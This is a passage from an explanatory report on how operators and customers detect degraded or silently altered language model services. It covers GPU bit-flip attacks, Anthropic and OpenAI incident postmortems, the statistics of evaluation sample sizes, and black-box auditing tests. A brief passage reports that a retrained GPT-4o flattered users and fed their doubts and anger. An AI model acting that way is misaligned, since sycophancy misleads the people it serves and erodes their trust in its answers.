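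Lin and colleagues could turn on ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. On the A6000, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one made the card unusable until a reset. In at least one word, three bits flipped and ECC "repaired" them wrongly, so the card continued with false data and reported no error. The researchers collected 94 reported errors while searching for errors that an attacker could use, far more than the number of silent ones.

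The attack failed on every other type of card that Lin and colleagues tested, including newer cards with GDDR6 and cards with HBM, the memory in most data-centre GPUs. All four vulnerable cards belong to Ampere, a generation of Nvidia GPUs from several years ago. That limits the risk to large language model services, but they do not rule out that later work could extend the attack to newer hardware.

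In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues used bit flips to crash the card and to gain full control of the computer. They did not experiment on models or measure any loss of accuracy. But an attacker with full control of a computer could change the weights in its memory directly, without any more bit flips.

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to turn on ECC, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported in July 2025. Nvidia published new guidance, Security Notice 5873, in August 2026. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, Nvidia still recommends ECC, and also advises customers to isolate the GPU from the rest of the computer's memory, monitor error reports and restrict untrusted programs. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, notes that GPUThor has no entry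 in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities because Rowhammer is a general weakness of memory chips, not specific to Nvidia.

Both attacks are laboratory demonstrations. TechSpot wrote in 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting GPUHammer, and no use of GPUThor outside the laboratory is publicly known. That could change after 15 November 2026, when the researchers plan to release their code, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

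An operator may be able to spot such an attack from a sudden rise in the number of errors ECC has corrected, but Lin and colleagues warn that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. A wrongly "repaired" word also does not trigger the mechanism that takes damaged memory out of use, because the card has not registered it as damaged.

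## Two periods of degraded Claude responses that evaluations missed

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has published two detailed reports on periods when users got worse answers than they should have. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) covers March and April 2026. The faults were in the software around the model, and neither report describes damage to weights, so the two cases don't show how much corruption a model tolerates. They are still evidence about detection, because users complained for weeks while the company's evaluations, the tests it runs to measure the quality of its models, mostly showed nothing alarming.

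| Fault | Began | First fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Unsuitable tokens given high probability | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler error in token selection | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
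| Limit on the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

### Three faults in 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across the servers, and the share rose. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Among requests made through Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at 0.18%, and among those made through Google's, it stayed below 0.0004%.

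The problem affected a larger share of users than of requests. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the active users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after 45 requests (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ = 0.30). But the requests were not independent. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too, so some users got many bad replies in a row and others got none.

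The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI processors. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A reply to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. According to Anthropic's first notice about Opus 4.1, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the trouble lasted 56.5 hours, from the evening of 25 August to the early hours of 28 August. These dates match the TPU fault. If it was the cause, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 within three days, but it remained in Sonnet 4 for another five.

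The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Claude's software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, then draws one of them at random. In December 2024, engineers had found that on TPUs this step occasionally dropped the most probable token, even at the setting where the model should always choose it. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, had converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, operations that should have ranked the same token first could rank different ones first. A hypothetical probability of 0.4010, for example, would round to 0.4004 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. If one operation found a maximum of 0.4010 and the next kept only tokens whose bfloat16 probabilities reached it, the software would drop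 the top token.

The engineers worked around this. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a second error. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the top tokens, and this method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. For certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, it sometimes returned completely wrong results. If it dropped a token with a probability of 0.95, a runner-up with a probability of 0.03 would have a 60% chance of being selected.

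Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and removed it there on 4 September. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. According to its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had resolved two faults, but did not list Opus 3 among the models affected by the second until three days later.

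### Why detection took weeks

Anthropic's usual checks at the time included benchmarks, safety evaluations, manual trials and an initial release to a small group. Anthropic says the evaluations missed the problems users were reporting partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model can write one stray word of Thai and still reach the right answer, so a test that grades only the final answer will mark the response correct. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary so much by chance that a small real decline is hard to detect.

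Complaints were hard to interpret because three faults with different symptoms overlapped. The first complaints, in early August, looked like the usual variation in user feedback. They rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not at first connect them with that day's change to the traffic. Privacy controls also often prevented staff from reading the conversations that contained bad replies. The compiler error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Similarly, the errors on ByteDance's defective GPUs became rarer when engineers recorded intermediate results.

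A fault that makes requests fail outright is far easier to notice. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) first reported a raised error rate and announced a fix six minutes later, although engineers may have known of the problem before the first notice.

### How many questions it takes to see a small loss

Anthropic did not publish how much accuracy the misrouted requests lost. Suppose they lost 20 points, falling from 80% to 60%. With 0.8% of requests affected, average accuracy falls by

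0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points

In a test of 1,000 questions sent through the same system, about eight would reach a wrong server, and the model would get one or two fewer right. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n questions and a true accuracy of p. With 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy, it is 1.26 percentage points, about eight times the loss the engineers would be trying to detect.

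Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such a test. The planner chooses how often to accept a false alarm, here 5%, and how often the test should detect a real difference, here 80% (this is called its power). When the intact and the suspect model each answer their own random sample of questions, the number that each must answer is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

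The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. To detect a fall from 80% to 79%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1659, and each model needs about 25,600 questions. The difference in accuracy enters as a square, so halving it requires four times as many questions. The same formula shows what dilution does to the hypothetical 20-point fault:

| Servers that answer the test | Fall in accuracy | Questions per model |
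|---|---|---|
| All, with 0.8% of requests affected | 0.16 points | about 980,000 |
| All, with 16% of requests affected | 3.2 points | about 2,600 |
| Only the wrong ones | 20 points | about 80 |

Sending eighty questions to each group of servers would have exposed a fault of this size. But engineers would have had to deliberately send short requests to the long-context servers, and they had no reason to, since they believed no short requests went there.

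A comparison also needs fewer questions when both models answer the same ones. Most questions are then easy for both or hard for both, and only those that one model gets right and the other wrong carry information. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that if two models are equally accurate and a share d of the results differ, the variance of the difference in their scores is d/n. The number of questions becomes

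n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

With d = 3%, detecting the fall from 80% to 79% takes about 2,350 questions, about an eleventh as many. Detecting the diluted loss of 0.16 points would still take about 92,000.

About 3% of a model's answers can switch between right and wrong even when nobody has meant to change the model. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with identical settings on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of the answers switched. Changing the processor or serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%, although accuracy moved by no more than 0.15 points. The switches come from the same rounding differences that keep ordinary training runs from matching exactly. Kübler and colleagues therefore object to Dutta and colleagues' treatment of switched answers as damage. They instead test whether newly wrong answers outnumber newly right ones by more than chance would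 explain.

They report that their method can detect a loss of 0.3 points, citing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose stored intermediate results they cut to 8 bits. The evidence for that loss is weak, because it was barely significant at the 5% level in two of their three tests, was not significant in the third, and was one of 17 comparisons. Their evidence for a loss of 0.8 points in the smaller Llama is very strong.

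Another of their results resembles the Anthropic incidents. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The same weights lost much less accuracy in different serving software, so they suspect a bug in the first program. The accuracy test revealed the problem immediately but could not show whether the weights or the software had caused it.

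Real tests are often less precise than these formulas suggest. Questions about the same passage are not independent, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a test needs roughly three to six times as many questions as someone relying on those standard errors would calculate. Repeating questions improves precision when a model's answers vary between attempts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

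A model may have lost accuracy even if a test finds no significant loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) therefore sets the largest acceptable difference in advance and counts two versions as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. Suppose two models answer 2,350 questions, and the second misses 41 that the first got right but correctly answers 29 that the first missed. The second scores half a percentage point lower, with an interval from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.1. Because the interval includes zero, an engineer checking only for a significant loss would pass the second model, but ruling out a loss of a full point would require more testing.

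### Three product changes in 2026

The complaints in spring 2026 were about Claude Code and two related products, the Agent SDK and Cowork. These products send the model instructions, the conversation history, and settings such as how long to reason. Anthropic traced the complaints to changes in what the products sent. The API, which other companies' programs use to reach the same models, was unaffected. Mint's *Did Anthropic 'dumb down' Claude Code?* quotes a post from an Anthropic account saying that the models themselves "didn't regress".

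On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning had sometimes made the program seem frozen. Before the change, its evaluations had found slightly worse answers on most tasks and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged how much the worse answers would matter to users. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

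The second change, on 26 March, introduced a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it took each step. Anthropic wanted to delete older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the restart faster and cheaper. Instead, the program deleted it again at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Usage limits also seemed to run out faster, probably because Anthropic could no longer reuse its earlier processing of the unaltered conversation.

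Human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch this error. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests would include. Two unrelated changes also obscured it. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displays reasoning and happened to suppress the error in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when testing the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

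On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

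Detecting a loss of that size does not require an enormous test. If "3%" means three points, 969 shared questions are enough, according to one of Miller's worked examples. Engineers probably missed the drop mainly because of which tests they ran, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also concludes that the original set was too narrow. But the more evaluations engineers run, the more false alarms they should expect. Chance is a less likely explanation for this drop because it appeared in two models, but Anthropic gave neither the number of questions nor a margin of error.

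Outside the company, Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing first, and that it reasoned less deeply. According to InfoQ, these symptoms closely match the three causes. But Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that she dated the decline from the start of the year, two months before the first of the three changes, so those changes may not explain all of the decline. Users were also sharing benchmark scores as proof of a decline. Techzine reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft objected because the earlier and later scores came from different sets of questions, and he found only limited differences where the questions overlapped.

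### The remedies of 2025 and the faults of 2026

After the first incident, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, continuous evaluation on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced approximate token selection with exact selection. These measures suit the faults of 2025. For example, continuous evaluation could reveal misrouting if the tests covered enough requests.

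The 2026 faults lay outside the model-serving layer, and the servers correctly answered the requests they received. An evaluation that sends questions straight to the API could run continuously and find nothing, because it includes neither Claude Code's instructions nor a conversation that has been idle for an hour, and it sets its own reasoning effort. Anthropic writes that it could immediately confirm that the serving layer was sound, which suggests that its monitoring there worked. It does not report how far it had carried out its 2025 promises, so the second incident is not evidence that they failed.

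Anthropic has now promised that more staff will use the exact version of the product that customers get, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's instructions. It also promised longer trials and gradual releases for changes that might make answers worse. Using complaints was the part of the 2025 plan that mattered most in 2026, since Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. But users can also miss problems. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who warned that in automated work, where nobody reads each reply, a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

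Engineers can check whether an evaluation is sensitive enough by running it on a version of the model they know is worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* did this with two versions that skip the model's later layers. The test ranked them correctly, but the losses were about twice as large as earlier measurements predicted, partly because the new test added multi-step problems. An evaluation can therefore detect a fault without accurately measuring how much it affects other kinds of work.

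### Comparable reports from OpenAI

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it. Answers also got worse when Codex had repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room. An error in token selection made the model switch languages in the middle of a reply, a symptom much like Anthropic's stray Thai. This error affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

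Neither the team's own use nor its main product measurements had shown a problem. To look for one, the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and modelled how user retention varied with hardware, software version and time of day. It also moved all OpenAI staff to the setup customers use, about six months before Anthropic promised a similar step.

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer John Zachary Fitch says the investigation still missed a fault. A security measure released on 1 October 2025 changed the settings that Codex passed to the programs it started. The fault appeared only in some installations of the released version, where those programs fell back to another way of working with no obvious error message. Fitch reported the fault and its cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release. This is his own account, and it does not establish how many of the earlier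 complaints the fault explains.

OpenAI found a problem much faster in April 2025, when it had changed the model itself. The retrained GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It finished the release on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. The change affected the model's general manner rather than a small share of requests, so normal responses did not hide it.

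Complaints alone are not proof of a fault. Users also accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse in the second half of 2023, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* recalls, and OpenAI denied having made significant changes to its models after release. A customer who wants to check such a denial with accuracy alone faces the same arithmetic as the provider. On 50 questions a day at a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone will usually produce scores anywhere between 69% and 91%. (Tests that compare the probabilities of single tokens need far fewer requests, as the next section shows.)

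## Hourly tests of 189 language model services for hidden changes

Customers of a commercial language model can check for themselves whether its replies change over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a provider serves one model. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes but had no way to confirm them.

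The test uses logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. A probability of 0.5 has a logprob of −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has a logprob of −4.6. Some services return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens along with the reply. Logprobs can shift even if the reply stays the same, so comparing them detects much smaller changes than comparing replies does.

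### How the test compares two periods

Logprobs fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it rounds. Successive requests may also go to different processors. A customer who expected identical numbers would therefore get constant false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues allow for the fluctuation in four steps:

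1. Send the same prompt N times in each of two periods, request one token of output each time, and record the logprobs.
2. Average each token's logprob over each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest logprob in that list, because the true value can't be higher.
3. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, āₜ and b̄ₜ, and average these differences over all n tokens:

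S = (1/n) Σ |āₜ − b̄ₜ|

4. Pool all 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N many times, and recalculate S for each split.

The last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the S for the real split into two periods should be typical of random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose a service returns only two tokens, and a customer collects three replies on each of two days:

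| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −1.18, −1.20, −1.22 |
| Tuesday | −0.59, −0.60, −0.61 | −0.98, −1.00, −1.02 |
| Difference between averages | 0.10 | 0.20 |

S is the average of 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.15. There are 20 ways to split six replies into two groups of three. Only the real split and the same split with the days swapped give 0.15, and every other split gives less than 0.08. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is not significant at the usual 5% level even though the replies from the two days don't overlap. With ten equally well separated replies per day, only 2 of 184,756 splits would give an S as high as the real split's.

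### Comparing sampled text

Most services don't return logprobs, so earlier tests used only the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from the service and from a reference, which can be a copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. They measure the similarity of two replies by the number of positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate

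D = (average similarity within the first sample) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

Suppose two reference replies match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service, but a reference reply and a service reply match at only 10. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. A permutation test can show whether 4 is more than chance would produce.

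With about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (a deliberate bias in word choice that makes a model's text recognisable). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 endpoints that served four Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than a different model's replies would have.

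*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the test less dependable. It always detected quantization in a smaller model less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Replies from the same model could also differ considerably between serving programs, so a statistically significant result does not show that a provider has altered the weights.

### 290 altered models

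To compare the methods on small changes, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which has 58 altered copies of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies on 1 to 512 conversations. In others they removed some of the weights, from 1 in 1,024 up to all of them, or added random noise to every weight. They mixed the logprob requests with unrelated traffic to imitate a busy server.

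They compared logprob tracking with model equality testing and with a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU. Each test used ten replies per prompt from each model. The detection score in the next table is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

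| Test | AUC | 95% interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Sampled text | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The algebra questions did well partly because the researchers compared how often each model answered each question correctly, then averaged the absolute differences. Gains on some questions therefore could not cancel losses on others, as they can in a total score. This method is close to counting changed answers, which is why 100 questions could detect changes that would take thousands to find from total accuracy (the previous section gives the sample sizes).

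The intervals for logprobs and algebra questions overlap, so the overall scores alone are weak evidence that logprobs are more sensitive. The difference is clearer for small changes. Taking an AUC of 0.9 as reliable detection, Chauvin and colleagues found these thresholds for pruning:

| Test | Share of weights removed before detection was reliable |
|---|---|
| Sampled text | 1 in 2 |
| Algebra questions | 1 in 16 |
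| Logprobs | 1 in 1,024 or fewer |

In a model with 8 billion parameters, one weight in 1,024 is about 8 million weights. Pruning that share was the mildest change in the pruning trial, so the true threshold for logprobs could be lower. The threshold for sampled text is high enough that a model could lose a large share of its weights and still pass a comparison of sampled text. It could pass an accuracy test too, because pruning half the weights with a method such as Wanda can leave a large model's accuracy almost unchanged.

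The yearly costs are for a customer who sends each prompt once an hour and pays $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. With hourly requests, it takes ten hours to collect ten replies after a change. Collecting ten fresh replies every hour would cost about $1.40 a year for logprobs.

The longest of 16 prompts, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the letter "x". One letter is enough to detect these changes because they alter weights throughout the model, so almost any input will show an effect.

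LoRA updates were hard to detect with any of the three methods. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. One LoRA step moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary fine-tuning step, which logprob tracking could detect. It took 256 LoRA steps to move the weights as far as one ordinary step.

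None of the 290 copies contained a single flipped bit, so the trial doesn't show how well the test would find one. A flip that destroys a super weight should be easy to detect, but a flip in a low-order fraction bit would probably change the logprobs by less than they normally fluctuate. In a mixture-of-experts model, damage to an expert that processes none of the prompt's tokens can't affect the logprobs. A customer worried about local damage would therefore need a varied set of prompts, even though a one-letter prompt was enough in this trial.

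### 37 suspected changes

In the field trial, Chauvin and colleagues compared the latest 24 hourly replies from each endpoint with the 24 before them. They calculated S every hour and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They did not use the permutation test's p-value for this decision.

A strict rule was necessary because the field trial involved about 375,000 hourly comparisons, or 42.8 years of observation when all the endpoints are added together. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. The rule also made the field trial much less sensitive than the laboratory trial. The invented change from Monday to Tuesday, with an S of 0.15, would not have qualified.

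| Provider | Endpoints | Years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The 37 changes affected 29 endpoints. The average rate across all providers was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every 14 months. At this rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes in their combined 6.9 years of observation, so finding none is unlikely to be luck. Small or gradual changes could still have occurred there, since they would not have met the rule.

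All but three of the changes were in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A provider can still serve a modified version of such a model or change the software around it, even though customers might expect the model to stay the same.

The researchers could not establish what had changed in any of these cases. It could be anything from new weights to a different processor. In June and July 2025 the researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

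A large S does not necessarily mean worse answers either. S gives every listed token equal weight, so tripling the probability of a very improbable token counts as much as tripling that of the top token. At one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same but were assigned to different tokens. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens and back. At a Crusoe endpoint, however, a different token became the most probable, which a user could notice.

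### Faults that hourly logprobs can miss

A short fault is hard to detect because it affects only part of a 24-hour window. A six-hour fault shifts the window's average by only a quarter of its full effect. A gradual change can also go undetected because each day differs little from the day before.

An hourly test is also unlikely to encounter a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a customer who sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. A test that compares logprobs could also miss the compiler error from the same period, because the error occurred after the model had calculated its probabilities.

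The test also requires a service that returns logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also obstruct the test by refusing requests for very short replies. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. A dishonest provider could instead recognise the letter "x" and send it to an unaltered model.

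### Tests that need only text

Three later tests work without logprobs from the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary replies with those from a local copy of the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which the model has two almost equally probable answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for a minority of replies that another model may have written.

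| Test | What the customer needs | Cost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based test | Text and a local copy | 100 requests and 10,000 local replies | Detects some 4-bit quantization, misses most 8-bit |
| Near-tied prompts | Text only | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour | AUC of 0.87 for one fine-tuning step |
| API-TAIL | Text and a local copy | Under $0.16 for 200 requests, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU | Usually detects another model behind 10% of replies |

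The rank-based test needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The local copy ranks each token of the reply among all possible next tokens, from most to least probable. The reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The customer then generates 100 local replies to the same prompt and calculates the share that score lower. If the service runs the same model, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If too many are high, the service's replies contain improbable tokens too often.

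Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power as they varied the share of requests answered by a quantized model, then averaged the power over all shares from 0 to 100%. With 4-bit models the average was 0.39 for Gemma, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.64 for Llama. With 8-bit models it was 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13. A test with no ability to detect the change would average about 0.05, its false-alarm rate, so the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral were practically undetectable. These averages can't be compared directly with the AUCs from TinyChange.

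The rank-based test works with ordinary user questions, which a dishonest provider can't easily recognise as a test. Formatting also affects it less than it affects model equality testing. On one service, model equality testing flagged Mistral in every trial because the replies lacked a space at the beginning. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, model equality testing flagged 21% of trials, similar to the 19% for the rank-based test.

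### Prompts with two equally probable answers

Near-tied prompts make small changes visible in text. Services usually let customers set a temperature T, which controls how random the choice of token is. If one token's score is higher than another's by d, and these are the only two candidates, the model picks the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose the two tokens are tied, so that d = 0 and each has a probability of 0.5. A small change to the model then raises d to 0.01. At T = 1, p increases only to 0.5025, and detecting the difference reliably would take hundreds of thousands of replies. At T = 0.001, p jumps to 0.99995, so a few replies are enough. The test works only with prompts where the two tokens are tied, because if d is already 1, the first token's probability at the low temperature is practically 1 before and after the change.

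To find them, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues send many very short prompts three times each at T = 0, where the service should always choose the most probable token. They keep the prompts that get more than one answer. Tokens can tie for most probable because models round their scores and because these scores fluctuate between requests. They then record 50 reference answers for each of five prompts. In each later test, they compare three new answers per prompt with the reference answers.

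On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this test had an AUC of about 0.9, close to that of logprob tracking. Model equality testing reached only 0.61 at the same cost. This test costs about the same per request as logprob tracking, and its quoted yearly cost is higher ($2.20 versus $0.14) mainly because it covers 15 requests an hour instead of one.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found at least one usable prompt on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how long they searched and whether they included models that must reason before they answer. That is much higher than the 23% for logprobs, although they had excluded free and expensive endpoints. The number of usable prompts can also differ between providers of the same model. In an earlier search, they found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service but none on Amazon's after nearly 15,000 requests.

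They monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public announcement. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. This match confirms that the test can detect a real change, but replacing the whole model is a far larger change than most damage to weights.

### Allowing for honest differences between providers

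A customer who compares a service with a local copy must also allow for legitimate differences in settings. Providers choose different temperatures, penalise repeated words or add their own instructions, often without documenting it. A sensitive test may flag all of these differences. Mei, Tian and colleagues therefore designed API-TAIL to ignore them and detect only when a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model.

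API-TAIL scores how surprising each reply is to the local copy. For every token, sₜ is the negative logprob, Hₜ is the value the model would expect on average, and σₜ² is the expected variance:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

API-TAIL adjusts the local copy's temperature until the average z is close to zero, which removes differences that affect all replies alike. It then flags the service if the number of replies with z above 3 exceeds a threshold, which was between 5 and 8 out of 200 in the trials. Mei, Tian and colleagues set the threshold by running the model locally with 16 to 19 different honest settings.

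They tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. In one trial with long replies, it detected that release at most 7% of the time, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the replies.

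In the trials with short replies, adapted versions of model equality testing and the rank-based test never detected 10% substitution once they had to accept the same range of settings from honest providers. Some of the sensitivity in earlier studies therefore depended on knowing exactly how an honest provider runs the model.

This tolerance makes API-TAIL less suitable for finding damaged weights. Its honest settings include 4-bit integer weights, so it is meant to accept changes of that size. On short replies, it flagged services with 4-bit floating-point weights in at most 1.3% of audits. It would also have missed the early stage of Anthropic's misrouting, when a sample of 200 requests would have contained fewer than two misrouted ones.

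Other tests use different kinds of output. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) regularly sampled replies to a fixed set of prompts and found that the same model was more stable with some providers than with others. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a served model and a reference model choose each available tool, such as a search program. This could reveal changes that a one-letter prompt would miss.

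Customers can test a service more strictly if they and the provider use the same random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices. *DiFR* (2025) compares a service's tokens with those of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same seed. Nearly all the tokens should match, so the customer doesn't have to infer a change from the spread of many random replies. But customers can't get a trusted copy if the provider keeps the weights secret.

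## Checks an operator can run on its own copy of a model

An operator that has a model's weights can compare the stored bits with a reference copy, check the processor's arithmetic, or run the same inputs through both copies, while a customer must infer the weights' condition from the model's replies. The operator's checks can detect far smaller changes than an accuracy score can, but each misses some kinds of damage completely.

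### Hashes and signatures

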